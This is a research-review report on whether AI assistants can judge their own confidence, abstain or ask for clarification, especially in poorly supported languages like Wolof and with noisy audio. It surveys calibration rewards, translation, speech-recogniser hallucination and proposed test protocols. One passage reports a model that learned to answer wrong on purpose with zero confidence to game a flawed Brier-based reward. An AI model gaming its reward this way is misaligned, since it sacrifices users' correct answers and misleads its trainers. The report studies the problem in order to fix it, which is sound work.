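| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration gap | Right answers, other collections | AUROC, other collections | Calibration gap, other collections |
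|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 points | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 points |

Training with the usual reward made the model much more accurate, but its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier score to the reward fixed most of this ranking problem and barely reduced accuracy. On the other collections, the ranking declined less than calibration, whose gap grew from 3 points to 21. Calibration is easier to repair, however.

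In a similar experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first showed one version of the model written examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. That version was the best calibrated, but it became clearly less accurate on other subjects. The researchers suspect that it lost some of its knowledge.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models with different rewards. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, was right on a set of questions from which they had removed some of the source texts.

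| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the Brier score counts double, a model that honestly states its probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. It can then get a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. The model seems to have learned to do this, because it lost the largest share of its right answers on the hard questions. The same reward did almost no damage on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer can't assume that a flawed reward is safe because it does little harm on one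 test.

Tan and colleagues also show that the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues lead to rewards of the same kind. Suppose each question's target is drawn at random from a suitable distribution that favors low targets, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the target. Its average score then equals 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score.

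Some sound rewards punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit an assistant that gives medical advice. But caution can reduce accuracy. The most cautious of these rewards lowered the share of correct answers on one set of easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, though it made little difference on most of the other tests.

These rewards treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that lacks a vital fact gets the highest reward by guessing and stating a confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should instead reply that there isn't enough information, and state full confidence in that. The guess is worse for the user unless the product hides it or turns it into a question.

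### Judging before answering

Before it attempts an answer, a model can also judge whether it will succeed. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Each model first attempted every training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The model then earned a point for choosing to solve a solvable problem or pass an unsolvable one to the stronger system, and lost a point for the wrong choice.

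The researchers compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the correct choice from examples. Fine-tuning on the choices alone badly damaged the models, which kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. The examples recorded what a model could do before fine-tuning, so it was learning to claim abilities that it was losing. With reinforcement learning, the models kept about 100% of their performance and usually judged their own abilities more accurately.

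The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on a scale where 1 means that every choice to solve or delegate was right.

| Training | Judging mathematics | Judging science | Judging programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The skill transferred well from science to mathematics but poorly in the other direction. The small model got 69% of mathematics problems right by itself. This rose to 80% when it could choose which problems to pass to a much larger model, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random.

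This kind of delegation helps when the assistant lacks skill, but not when the father hasn't mentioned his daughter's weight.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models often notice early that information is missing, but keep reasoning and answer anyway. They therefore reward a model for responding correctly, whether by answering or abstaining, and penalise any reasoning after it first mentions missing information.

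Suppose a model writes 40 sentences of reasoning and notes in the tenth that the daughter's weight is missing, so three-quarters of its reasoning comes after that point. Under the formula, the model earns 0.13 if it guesses a dose and 0.63 if it abstains. If it instead stops after 12 sentences and abstains, it earns 0.92.

The training made four small models abstain more reliably, by 15 or 18 points on average (the paper gives both figures), and shortened their reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simpler reward with no penalty for long reasoning also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from practising on unanswerable questions. The training's length penalty mainly saves computing, and it reduces accuracy less than penalising all long reasoning, which lowered it by 9 points.

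About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing. Most everyday requests can be answered and come with no such warning. A developer who used this mix to train a general assistant would have to check that the assistant hadn't started asking for clarification when requests were already clear.

### Confidence in the answer and in the reading

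Most of this work on confidence trains a model to predict whether its answer is right, and assumes that the model has read the question correctly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case because it considers only the prompt and the reply, neither of which shows what kind of phone the user meant.

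The difference matters because the same confidence can call for different responses. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance of a right answer is the chance that the assistant understood the request, multiplied by the chance that it can answer the request it understood. Here are two invented cases:

| Request | Chance it understood | Chance of a right answer if it did | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
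| A question about paracetamol, recorded beside a running tap | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| A clearly typed question about a rare medicine | 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the assistant should ask the father to repeat what he said. In the second, repeating the question wouldn't help, so the assistant should look up the medicine or send him to a pharmacist. An assistant that has only the overall figure can't choose between these responses.

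Training a model to predict whether its answers are correct could still teach it something about misunderstanding. If the training included misheard messages and graded each answer by what the speaker meant, the model would have to allow for mishearing to predict its own success. But it would produce a single number that combined the chance of misunderstanding the request with the chance of answering it wrongly.

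### Training a model to judge what it understood

A developer could instead train a model to predict whether it understood a request. M R and colleagues' method already includes most of what this requires, since it compares a reconstructed request with the complete original. But the method removes details from the request, so the model learns to find out what a user left out. The model isn't tested on whether it can recover something the user did say, and it isn't asked to report its confidence.

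The following adaptation is a proposal, not a tested method:

1. Collect clear and complete requests, and list the details that matter in each.
2. Make damaged copies by adding noise to a recording, blurring a photo or having a fluent speaker translate the text into a language the model knows poorly. Keep many of the clear originals in the mix.
3. Show the model one copy. Have it restate the request in a language it knows well and give its confidence in each detail.
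4. Compare the restatement with the original list.
5. Reward each correct detail with 1 point, and subtract the Brier score for the stated confidence.

Suppose the father's original message says that his daughter had 15 ml of paracetamol at noon, and the model hears "fifty".

| Detail | Original | Restatement | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | 0.95 | 1.00 |
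| Time | Noon | Noon | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Amount | 15 ml | 50 ml | 0.90 | −0.81 |

If the model had stated a confidence of 0.3 in the amount, its penalty would have been only 0.09. Over many recordings, it should learn which kinds of sounds it tends to confuse. An assistant that has learned this could ask the user about only the amount.

A phrase that the model overlooks won't appear in its restatement. The model should therefore also predict what share of the original details its restatement will contain, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. If it predicts 90% and the restatement contains half of them, the penalty is 0.16. If the prediction is low, the assistant would know to ask the father to repeat everything or switch to French.

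The checker's job would be easy because it would compare two texts in a language it knows well and wouldn't need to understand Wolof. The pairs also help show why a model failed. If it answers the clear copy correctly and the damaged one wrongly, the damage probably caused the error. If it fails on both, it may not know the answer.

The method could go wrong in several ways. A model might fill a gap with the most common value and often be right, so the developer should vary the amounts and times at random. It might repeat words without understanding them, so the checker should sometimes ask a question that depends on the meaning, such as which medicine she can have next. It might also repeat an ambiguous phrase. "When can she have it again?" matches the father's words exactly but doesn't show which medicine the model interpreted "it" to mean, so the original list would have to name the medicine.

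The model might also learn a shortcut, such as stating low confidence whenever a recording is noisy. That would be better than nothing, but it wouldn't tell the assistant which number to check. Yang and colleagues' models might have learned a similar shortcut, recognising which collection a problem came from instead of judging the problem itself. To check, the researchers shuffled each model's choices among problems from the same collection, and found that the real choices scored 3 to 10 points higher than the shuffled ones. A developer could run the same test on equally noisy recordings.

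Poor translations would be harder to deal with. If a translation omits the time of the last dose, the checker will mark the model wrong for missing a detail that wasn't in the message. Machine translation is least reliable in the languages where the training matters most, so the developer would need people to write or check the messages. The results from Damani and colleagues also suggest that calibration would get worse on unfamiliar material. The final test should therefore include messages from real users, as well as languages and kinds of noise that were absent from training.

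A developer could first test an existing model, without training it, by having it restate a few hundred clear and damaged requests and state its confidence in each detail. If those confidence scores already rank correct details well above wrong ones, ordinary software could use them to decide what to ask. If their AUROC is near 0.5, which is no better than chance, training would have to teach the model to distinguish correct details from wrong ones as well as to report its confidence.

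## Does self-assessment hold in languages the model knows poorly?

When a model performs markedly worse in a language than in its best ones, its confidence is usually a poorer guide to its mistakes in that language. Because an assistant is likely to make more mistakes in Wolof than in English, a Wolof speaker needs its self-assessment more than an English speaker does, but is likely to get a less reliable one.

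### How well models understand different languages

Plenty of training text in a language doesn't guarantee that a model understands it. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested three models, now old, on short scenarios in 12 languages. One scenario combined "John deceived Mary" with "Lucy was deceived by Mary", followed by the question of whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They ran each model 40 times per language and gave the same questions to 40 native speakers of each language. The table shows the estimated accuracy in five of the languages.

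| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

None of the three models did best in English, and accuracy was generally higher in languages with vocabulary close to that of Spanish. All three did worst in Japanese, though the web has plenty of Japanese text. The scenarios test whether a reader can keep track of who did what to whom, so these scores don't mean the models misread 40% of ordinary Japanese messages. But mixing up who did what to whom could matter in a message about which child had which medicine.

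A model can also understand part of a language it is weak in through a related one. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) tested 45 models, also now old, on 630 questions from official exams in Luxembourgish, which is closely related to German. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% right at beginner level and 69% at the highest level, while the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57% to 33%. In the vocabulary questions, the models had most trouble with idioms and native words, which they couldn't easily infer from other languages. A model that relies on such similarities may understand most of a sentence but miss a phrase that has no German equivalent.

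*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) separates reading from other skills by changing only the language of the article. Five models read the same professionally translated articles, then answered the same questions in English. Their answers scored about 17% lower on average when the article was in one of 16 other languages, and 13% lower when it was in Portuguese, which has far more text online than most of the 16. The losses were largest on questions about facts stated in the text, which would include the time of a last dose, rather than on questions that required interpretation.

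On some tests, the newest large models score nearly as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows each model's score in four languages as a share of its English score.

| Model | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
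| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In earlier figures from Anthropic, older Claude models scored 53% to 80% as high in Yoruba as in English, though on a different translation of the test. The remaining gap is largest for Haiku, the smallest of the four current models. Wolof isn't among the languages listed. The models also ran at their highest effort setting, which a free health service might not be able to afford.

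Developers can't rely on a model's own account of which languages it supports. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models claim to support languages they can't reliably identify in a piece of text. An assistant that doesn't recognise a message as Wolof is unlikely to judge accurately how well it understood the message.

### Confidence in African languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight families of open models on a test in 15 languages. In all eight, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less well outside English. Llama 3's AUROC, a measure of this ranking, was 0.80 in English and averaged 0.64 in the other languages. Qwen3's fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

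Grimbly worked out what such a drop costs people who use an assistant in 16 African languages, including Wolof. Most of the analysis covers seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They answered 500 multiple-choice questions per language from a test called AfriMMLU, and Grimbly measured their confidence in three ways:

- the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer
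- a percentage that the model stated in words
- how often the model gave the same answer when asked ten times

The first measure had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence did worse in both, at 0.71 and 0.54. Repeated answers performed much like the first measure.

Grimbly then let each model skip the questions it was least sure of until its error rate was no higher than in English. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. They could answer about 20% in Swahili, the best of the 16 languages, and less than 10% in most of the others.

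Half of the shortfall comes from getting fewer answers right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in English and 35 of 100 in Wolof. If its confidence ranked every right Wolof answer above every wrong one, it could answer 50 questions, 35 right and 15 wrong, before its error rate passed the English level of 30%. In general, the largest share of questions it can answer at the English error rate is its accuracy in the weak language divided by its accuracy in English. This ratio averaged 50.8% for Grimbly's models.

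The fall from 50.8% to 7.6% happened because the models did poorly at ranking their answers by confidence. Some of the answers they were surest of were wrong, so the error rate passed the limit almost immediately.

Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the stated confidences but not their order, so the same wrong answers still rank highest. When Grimbly recalibrated the models for each language, the average calibration gap fell from 43 points to about 5, but the share of questions they could answer stayed at about 7.5%. To raise that share, a model has to get more answers right or get better at telling which ones are wrong.

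Larger models didn't solve the problem. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The current Claude models are in a much better position, at least in Yoruba. By the same formula, Fable 5.2 could answer up to 98.5% of the Yoruba questions on Anthropic's test while keeping its error rate at its English level, and Haiku 5.5 could answer up to 87%. How close they come to those limits depends on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which Anthropic's figures don't cover.

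### Weaker confidence or harder questions?

The gap in AUROC could exist even if models judge themselves equally well in African languages. Confidence is most useful when a test mixes easy questions with hard ones, because a model can be sure of the easy ones and right about them. Few questions are easy for a model that reads Wolof badly.

Grimbly therefore compared the African-language questions with a different selection of English questions. Grimbly measured each English question's difficulty by the share of 5,226 other models that had got it wrong, or by the errors of the other models in the study.

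| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.22 |
| All, with right answers discarded at random until accuracy matches | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | About 0 |
| Questions of equal difficulty in English | −0.12 to −0.20 |

The self-assessment gap between English and the African languages disappears when hard English questions are used to match accuracy, but mainly because confidence in English also predicts correctness poorly on those questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Comparing questions of equal difficulty leaves most of the gap, but difficulty was measured in English, and the models still got fewer of the African versions right at almost every level.

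So we can't tell from the study whether the models' confidence is weaker or the questions are harder for them. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to improve the models, but a developer has to deal with the 7.6% either way.

### One threshold for every language

Many products use one confidence threshold for all users. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* with services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. A developer gives the service a fixed list of options, such as "set an alarm" or "play music", and the service returns a probability for each. If the top probability is at least 0.9, the product acts on that option. Otherwise, it passes the request to a person.

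For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in all three languages, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. The product would answer the English speaker immediately and make the other two wait for a person.

Across 1,000 requests in 51 languages, gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold on 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. English had the highest rate on all three services. The models made more mistakes in other languages, but that explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version still cleared the threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average.

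At most 8.2% of the accepted requests were wrong in any language, so the threshold protected people from mistakes, but it also held back many right answers. Gpt-6-luna answered 32% of all Swahili requests correctly but with confidence below the threshold. In Grimbly's study, by contrast, the models had far too much confidence in wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Because the direction of the error depends on the model, a developer can't assume that a weak language always needs a stricter threshold, or always a looser one.

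Giving each language its own threshold doesn't close the gap with English. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the services still accepted 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language. Lowering a threshold lets through more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and the two are harder to separate outside English.

Setting these thresholds also takes data that developers often lack in languages the model knows poorly. Yao and colleagues used a statistical test to find thresholds that would keep errors below 5% with 90% confidence. With 300 labelled requests per language, the test found a threshold in 63% of trials on Microsoft's service and 55% on Perplexity's. On OpenAI's service, it found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 requests per language.

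Most such tests consist of English sentences and their translations, which could favour English. Yao and colleagues checked this with 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. Human translators then translated them into English, so any awkward wording should have been in the English versions. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version still cleared the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often.

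### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant might still notice a gap in a request even if it is bad at judging its own answers. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Faithful* with mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. They used 313 problems that had a solution and 1,102 versions that didn't, because an essential fact was missing or contradicted another.

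The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. One classifier worked for all three languages, though slightly better in English, which suggests that the models represent a missing fact in much the same way across languages. They then checked how often the models' replies matched the classifier's output. The table shows the results for the unsolvable problems, with an ordinary prompt and with one that let the model say a problem had no solution.

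| Model | English: ordinary | English: warned | Greek: ordinary | Greek: warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 76% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 51% | 80% | 51% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 51% | 31% | 52% |

The paper's title refers to the finding that the more multilingual models, such as Gemma and Qwen, were slightly less faithful to their internal signal in English. But the difference is only a few points, while the warning changed the results by up to 50 points. The warning also had a drawback, because these models rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

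Training a model further in one language didn't clearly improve its judgement. With the warning, a version of Llama adapted to Greek rejected more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, but it also rejected more solvable ones. It seems to have become more likely to abstain in Greek without getting much better at recognising when it should.

There is far more text in French and Greek than in Wolof, so these results may not carry over to it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer worked less well in languages such as Tamil and Nepali. Aya-13B could give useful confidence scores in well-resourced languages, but in the others it gave almost every question the same score, such as 0.8.

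Feng and colleagues improved on this by having the model criticise its own answer in related languages:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three comments on whether the answer is correct, each in a language related to the user's.
3. It reads the comments and decides whether the answer is true.
4. It abstains if it decides the answer is false.

With this method, GPT-4 chose correctly between answering and abstaining 68% of the time in seven low-resource languages, compared with 62% when the comments were in English and 61% when they were in the user's own language. In well-resourced languages, the method reached 79%. These models are now old, and the questions were machine-translated, but the method could still be worth trying because it needs no training.

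### Translating the request first

An assistant can translate a request into English and then judge its confidence in the translation. Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 mini as the translator. The table shows the share of requests that cleared the 0.9 threshold.

| Service | English | Swahili | Swahili, translated | Javanese | Javanese, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 58% | 27% | 57% |
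| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 76% | 55% | 76% |

Translation nearly removed the gap for these languages. It helped less in Khmer, where only 45% to 60% of the translated requests cleared the threshold. When each language again had its own threshold, set to allow 5% errors, English still led the average language by 7 to 14 points. So some of the confidence that translation added was unjustified. On OpenAI's service, for example, the error rate among accepted Swahili requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

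Translation helped less in Grimbly, raising accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 and closing only about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. That study used an older translation system on exam questions, while Yao and colleagues used a newer one on short commands, which are probably easier to translate.

The translator also has to know the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sent texts through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 for quality on well-resourced languages and 75 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 44. Mistakes can build up over several translations, so a single translation should do less damage. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that translation corrects misunderstandings in low-resource languages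 but sometimes makes correct answers wrong.

A fluent translation can also hide what the assistant failed to understand. If the translator drops the phrase about the last dose from the father's Wolof message, the English will still read like a complete request, and the assistant will be confident about the wrong question. The translator may also resolve an ambiguity without telling the assistant. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so a translator working into English often has to guess which one to use.

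An assistant that translates a message before answering it should keep the original. It could also translate the message twice, using different systems, and compare the important details. If one translation mentions noon and the other gives no time, the assistant can ask whether the user meant noon.

### Which language to ask in

A clarifying question would naturally be in the user's own language, but the assistant may write that language as badly as it reads it. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* found that models differ most in low-resource languages, where they are much less reliable at replying in the requested language. If the assistant doesn't understand the user's reply, the question has only wasted the user's time.

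Asking in French would solve this if the father speaks it, but he may have written in Wolof because he doesn't, or because he can't explain his daughter's illness as precisely in French. Switching languages without comment could also look like a refusal to deal with Wolof.

A good compromise is to ask a question in Wolof that the father can answer with almost no Wolof. If the assistant isn't sure of the amount, it can write "15 ml or 50 ml?" with a few words of Wolof around it, and he can reply with a number. Native speakers could write such questions in advance, about amounts, times, ages and weights. The assistant would only have to choose one and fill in the numbers.

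If the assistant understood too little even for that, it could ask, in both Wolof and French, whether he can write in French. His yes or no would determine whether further questions are worthwhile. If he can't, the assistant should hand the request to a Wolof speaker or admit that it can't help.

Script also affects how well a model handles a language. Anthropic advises people to write in a language's native script rather than transliterating it. In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026), standard Arabic scored 20% in Latin letters in all five conditions, compared with 67% to 80% in Arabic script. The spacing of the scores suggests the test had only about 30 questions per language, but the difference is large. An assistant that can't follow an Arabic message in Latin letters could ask the user to type it in Arabic script before giving up on the language.

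### A test for weak languages

Few studies examine how assistants ask for clarification in languages they know poorly. The tests by Tao and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues used mostly Chinese and Korean, which both have plenty of text. Nearly all the research on languages that models know less well measures whether a model picks the right option from a list.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined about 310,000 real conversations in the 20 languages people use most with Claude, and suggests that Claude's behaviour varies with language. Claude tended to be more open about its errors and uncertainty in Dutch and to give more polished and confident answers in Indonesian, even after Anthropic accounted for differences in topic and task. But the conversations were about subjective matters, and the study didn't count clarifying questions.

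A developer could test this directly. The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above:

1. Have native speakers write everyday requests in each language, without an English original. Other speakers then translate each one into the remaining languages.
2. Make a clear and an unclear version of every request. Speakers should check that the unclear version is unclear in their language too, since "it" may be ambiguous in English but not in a language whose pronouns distinguish the two medicines.
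3. Add requests in regional dialects, in Latin letters where people type that way, and in a mixture of languages, such as Wolof with French words for medicines and times.
4. Let the assistant respond freely. In a separate run, have it restate the request in a language it knows well, and have people who speak both languages check the restatement.
5. If the assistant asks a question, have a speaker answer it in the same language, and check whether the assistant then gets the request right.

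The restatement is important because the best response depends on what the assistant understood as well as on what the user wrote.

| Request | Restatement correct | Restatement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Answer | Ask the user to repeat or rephrase, or admit that it didn't understand |
| Unclear | Ask about the missing detail, or state an assumption | Say which part it didn't follow |

Without the restatement, a test would count every question about a clear request as needless. But if the assistant misread the father's message, it was right to ask him to rephrase it. A refusal is needless only if the assistant understood the request and can answer it correctly when told to try.

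The developer should count wrong guesses, needless questions and needless refusals separately. The table shows invented results for 100 requests in each language.

| Result | English | Wolof, assistant A | Wolof, assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong guess | 8 | 44 | 6 |
| Needless question | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Needless refusal | 2 | 2 | 35 |

Both assistants respond well to half of the Wolof requests. But A would give many parents a wrong dose, while B would send away many people it could have helped. A's developer should make it ask or abstain more often, and B's should probably lower the confidence B needs before it answers.

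The comparison with English must also account for how difficult the requests are. Following Grimbly, the developer should report both the raw gap and the gap among requests of similar difficulty. English scores are a poor measure of difficulty, because they correlated at only 0.35 with scores on the same AfriMMLU questions in African languages. The developer could measure it better by asking speakers of each language to rate how hard the requests are to understand, or by using other models' error rates in that language.

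With only 100 requests per language, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. About 400 requests would reduce the margin to 5 points. Paying native speakers to write and check that many requests is expensive, but a developer could start with the one or two languages that its users write most among those the model knows poorly.

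## Does self-assessment hold when the input is noisy?

Noise should be easier to handle than a language the model barely knows, because the father can turn off the tap and repeat the number. But the assistant can ask him to do that only if it detects that it missed something. Speech and vision models often fill in damaged input with something plausible instead, and they are more likely to detect a large gap than a single missing word.

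### How a weak signal turns into fluent text

A speech recogniser produces a transcript from the sound and from learned patterns of which words tend to go together. In a clear recording, the sound mostly determines the transcript. As the sound gets weaker, the learned patterns count for more, and if nobody is speaking, the transcript depends on them alone.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains why Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, produces text that nobody spoke. The part that writes the transcript is a language model trained to produce fluent text. It is very bad at stopping before it writes anything, which it has to do to leave a recording blank.

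Zolkepli ran three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 1,810 recordings without speech. All three wrote something for every recording. Sometimes that was only a full stop, so the table shows how often they wrote words.

| Recording | Number | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise of a quiet room | 42 | 86% | 62% | 60% |
| Music | 600 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 99% | 90% | 81% |

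Some of the music may contain singing. The test also ran Whisper without safeguards that many products add, such as a separate program that checks whether anyone is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which large-v3 wrote text for only 40.3% of recordings without speech, so the rate evidently depends on the sounds and the settings.

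The problem barely shows up in tests on clean recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where large-v3 wrote words when nobody was speaking, or repeated itself six or more times in a row. Such clips made up 55% of the clips from AudioSet, which contains YouTube sound with heavy background noise, but only 0.01% of a collection of carefully read speech.

Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, which other developers had tuned on Malay speech and on recordings without speech, produced words for only 17% of the quiet-room recordings. But it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3.

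Zolkepli did better by also training on clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The model then had to learn when the phrases were actually spoken. The best version wrote words for 2% of the quiet-room recordings and recovered 83% of the phrases, but it made more mistakes on average across 58 languages.

### What the transcript leaves out

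Many voice assistants turn speech into text and pass the text to a language model. If the sound of a running tap obscures "fifteen" in the father's message and the recogniser writes "fifty", the language model receives "She had fifty millilitres at noon". The transcript leaves out the sound of the tap, so nothing in it shows that the number is in doubt.

The assistant might still find 50 ml implausible for a small child and ask whether the amount is right. This check would catch absurd amounts but miss a mix-up between two plausible ones.

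*Careless Whisper* (2024), as Zolkepli summarises it, found these inventions in transcripts of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from a collection of such speech through Whisper, and about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims of authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

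A developer can give the language model more than the transcribed words. The speech recogniser Whisper also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and its original software can use that estimate to reject a transcript. But vLLM, a program for running models in products, has no such setting, so the warning can be lost even though Whisper produced it. An assistant that receives a transcript with the doubtful words marked, or can go back to the recording, at least has a chance to ask about the right number.

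Some newer models take in the sound directly and need no transcript, so they could in principle hear that the tap was running.

### Asking for a repeat

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models ask for help when a recording lacks a word they need. The test used 1,000 recordings of short conversations and 1,000 longer recordings, each with a typed question. In one short conversation, the first speaker says that pasta is their favourite food, and the second says, "I like steak the most." The question is what the second speaker's favourite food is.

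Each model received three versions of a recording:

1. the original
2. a copy with noise over a minor word, such as "the" or "my", which leaves the question answerable
3. a copy with noise over the answer, in this case "steak"

The first two versions measure how often the model answers correctly. For the third, the model earns 1 point if it identifies what is missing and asks for clarification, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for any other answer. Human listeners checked that the question couldn't be answered from the third version. The prompt didn't mention that a recording might be damaged.

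The table shows the results, with the points as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Short recordings: right answers | Short recordings: repair score | Long recordings: right answers | Long recordings: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% |
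| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3% | 3.1% | 51.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 10.1% |

Models that understood speech well didn't necessarily handle missing words well. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77% of the short questions correctly but almost never indicated that a word was missing. Gemini 2.5 did best on the short recordings but fell behind GPT-4o and DeSTA2.5-Audio on the long ones. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

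Huang and colleagues combine the two measures into one score with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either measure is low. A model with 80% right answers and a repair score of 20% scores 32%, while an ordinary average would give it 50%. This prevents a model from earning a high score by answering everything or by answering nothing.

The repair score is harder to interpret, because a model would get 50% either by asking a good question half the time and inventing an answer the other half, or by saying "I don't know" every time. In the paper's example of good behaviour, four models respond to the missing "steak" by saying that the recording doesn't give the answer, and none asks for a repeat. This is partly because the user typed a question about other people's conversation and might be unable to repeat anything.

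In the paper's example of a failure, the first speaker likes Miami and noise covers the second speaker's "Boston". All the models shown named another city instead of indicating that they had missed the word.

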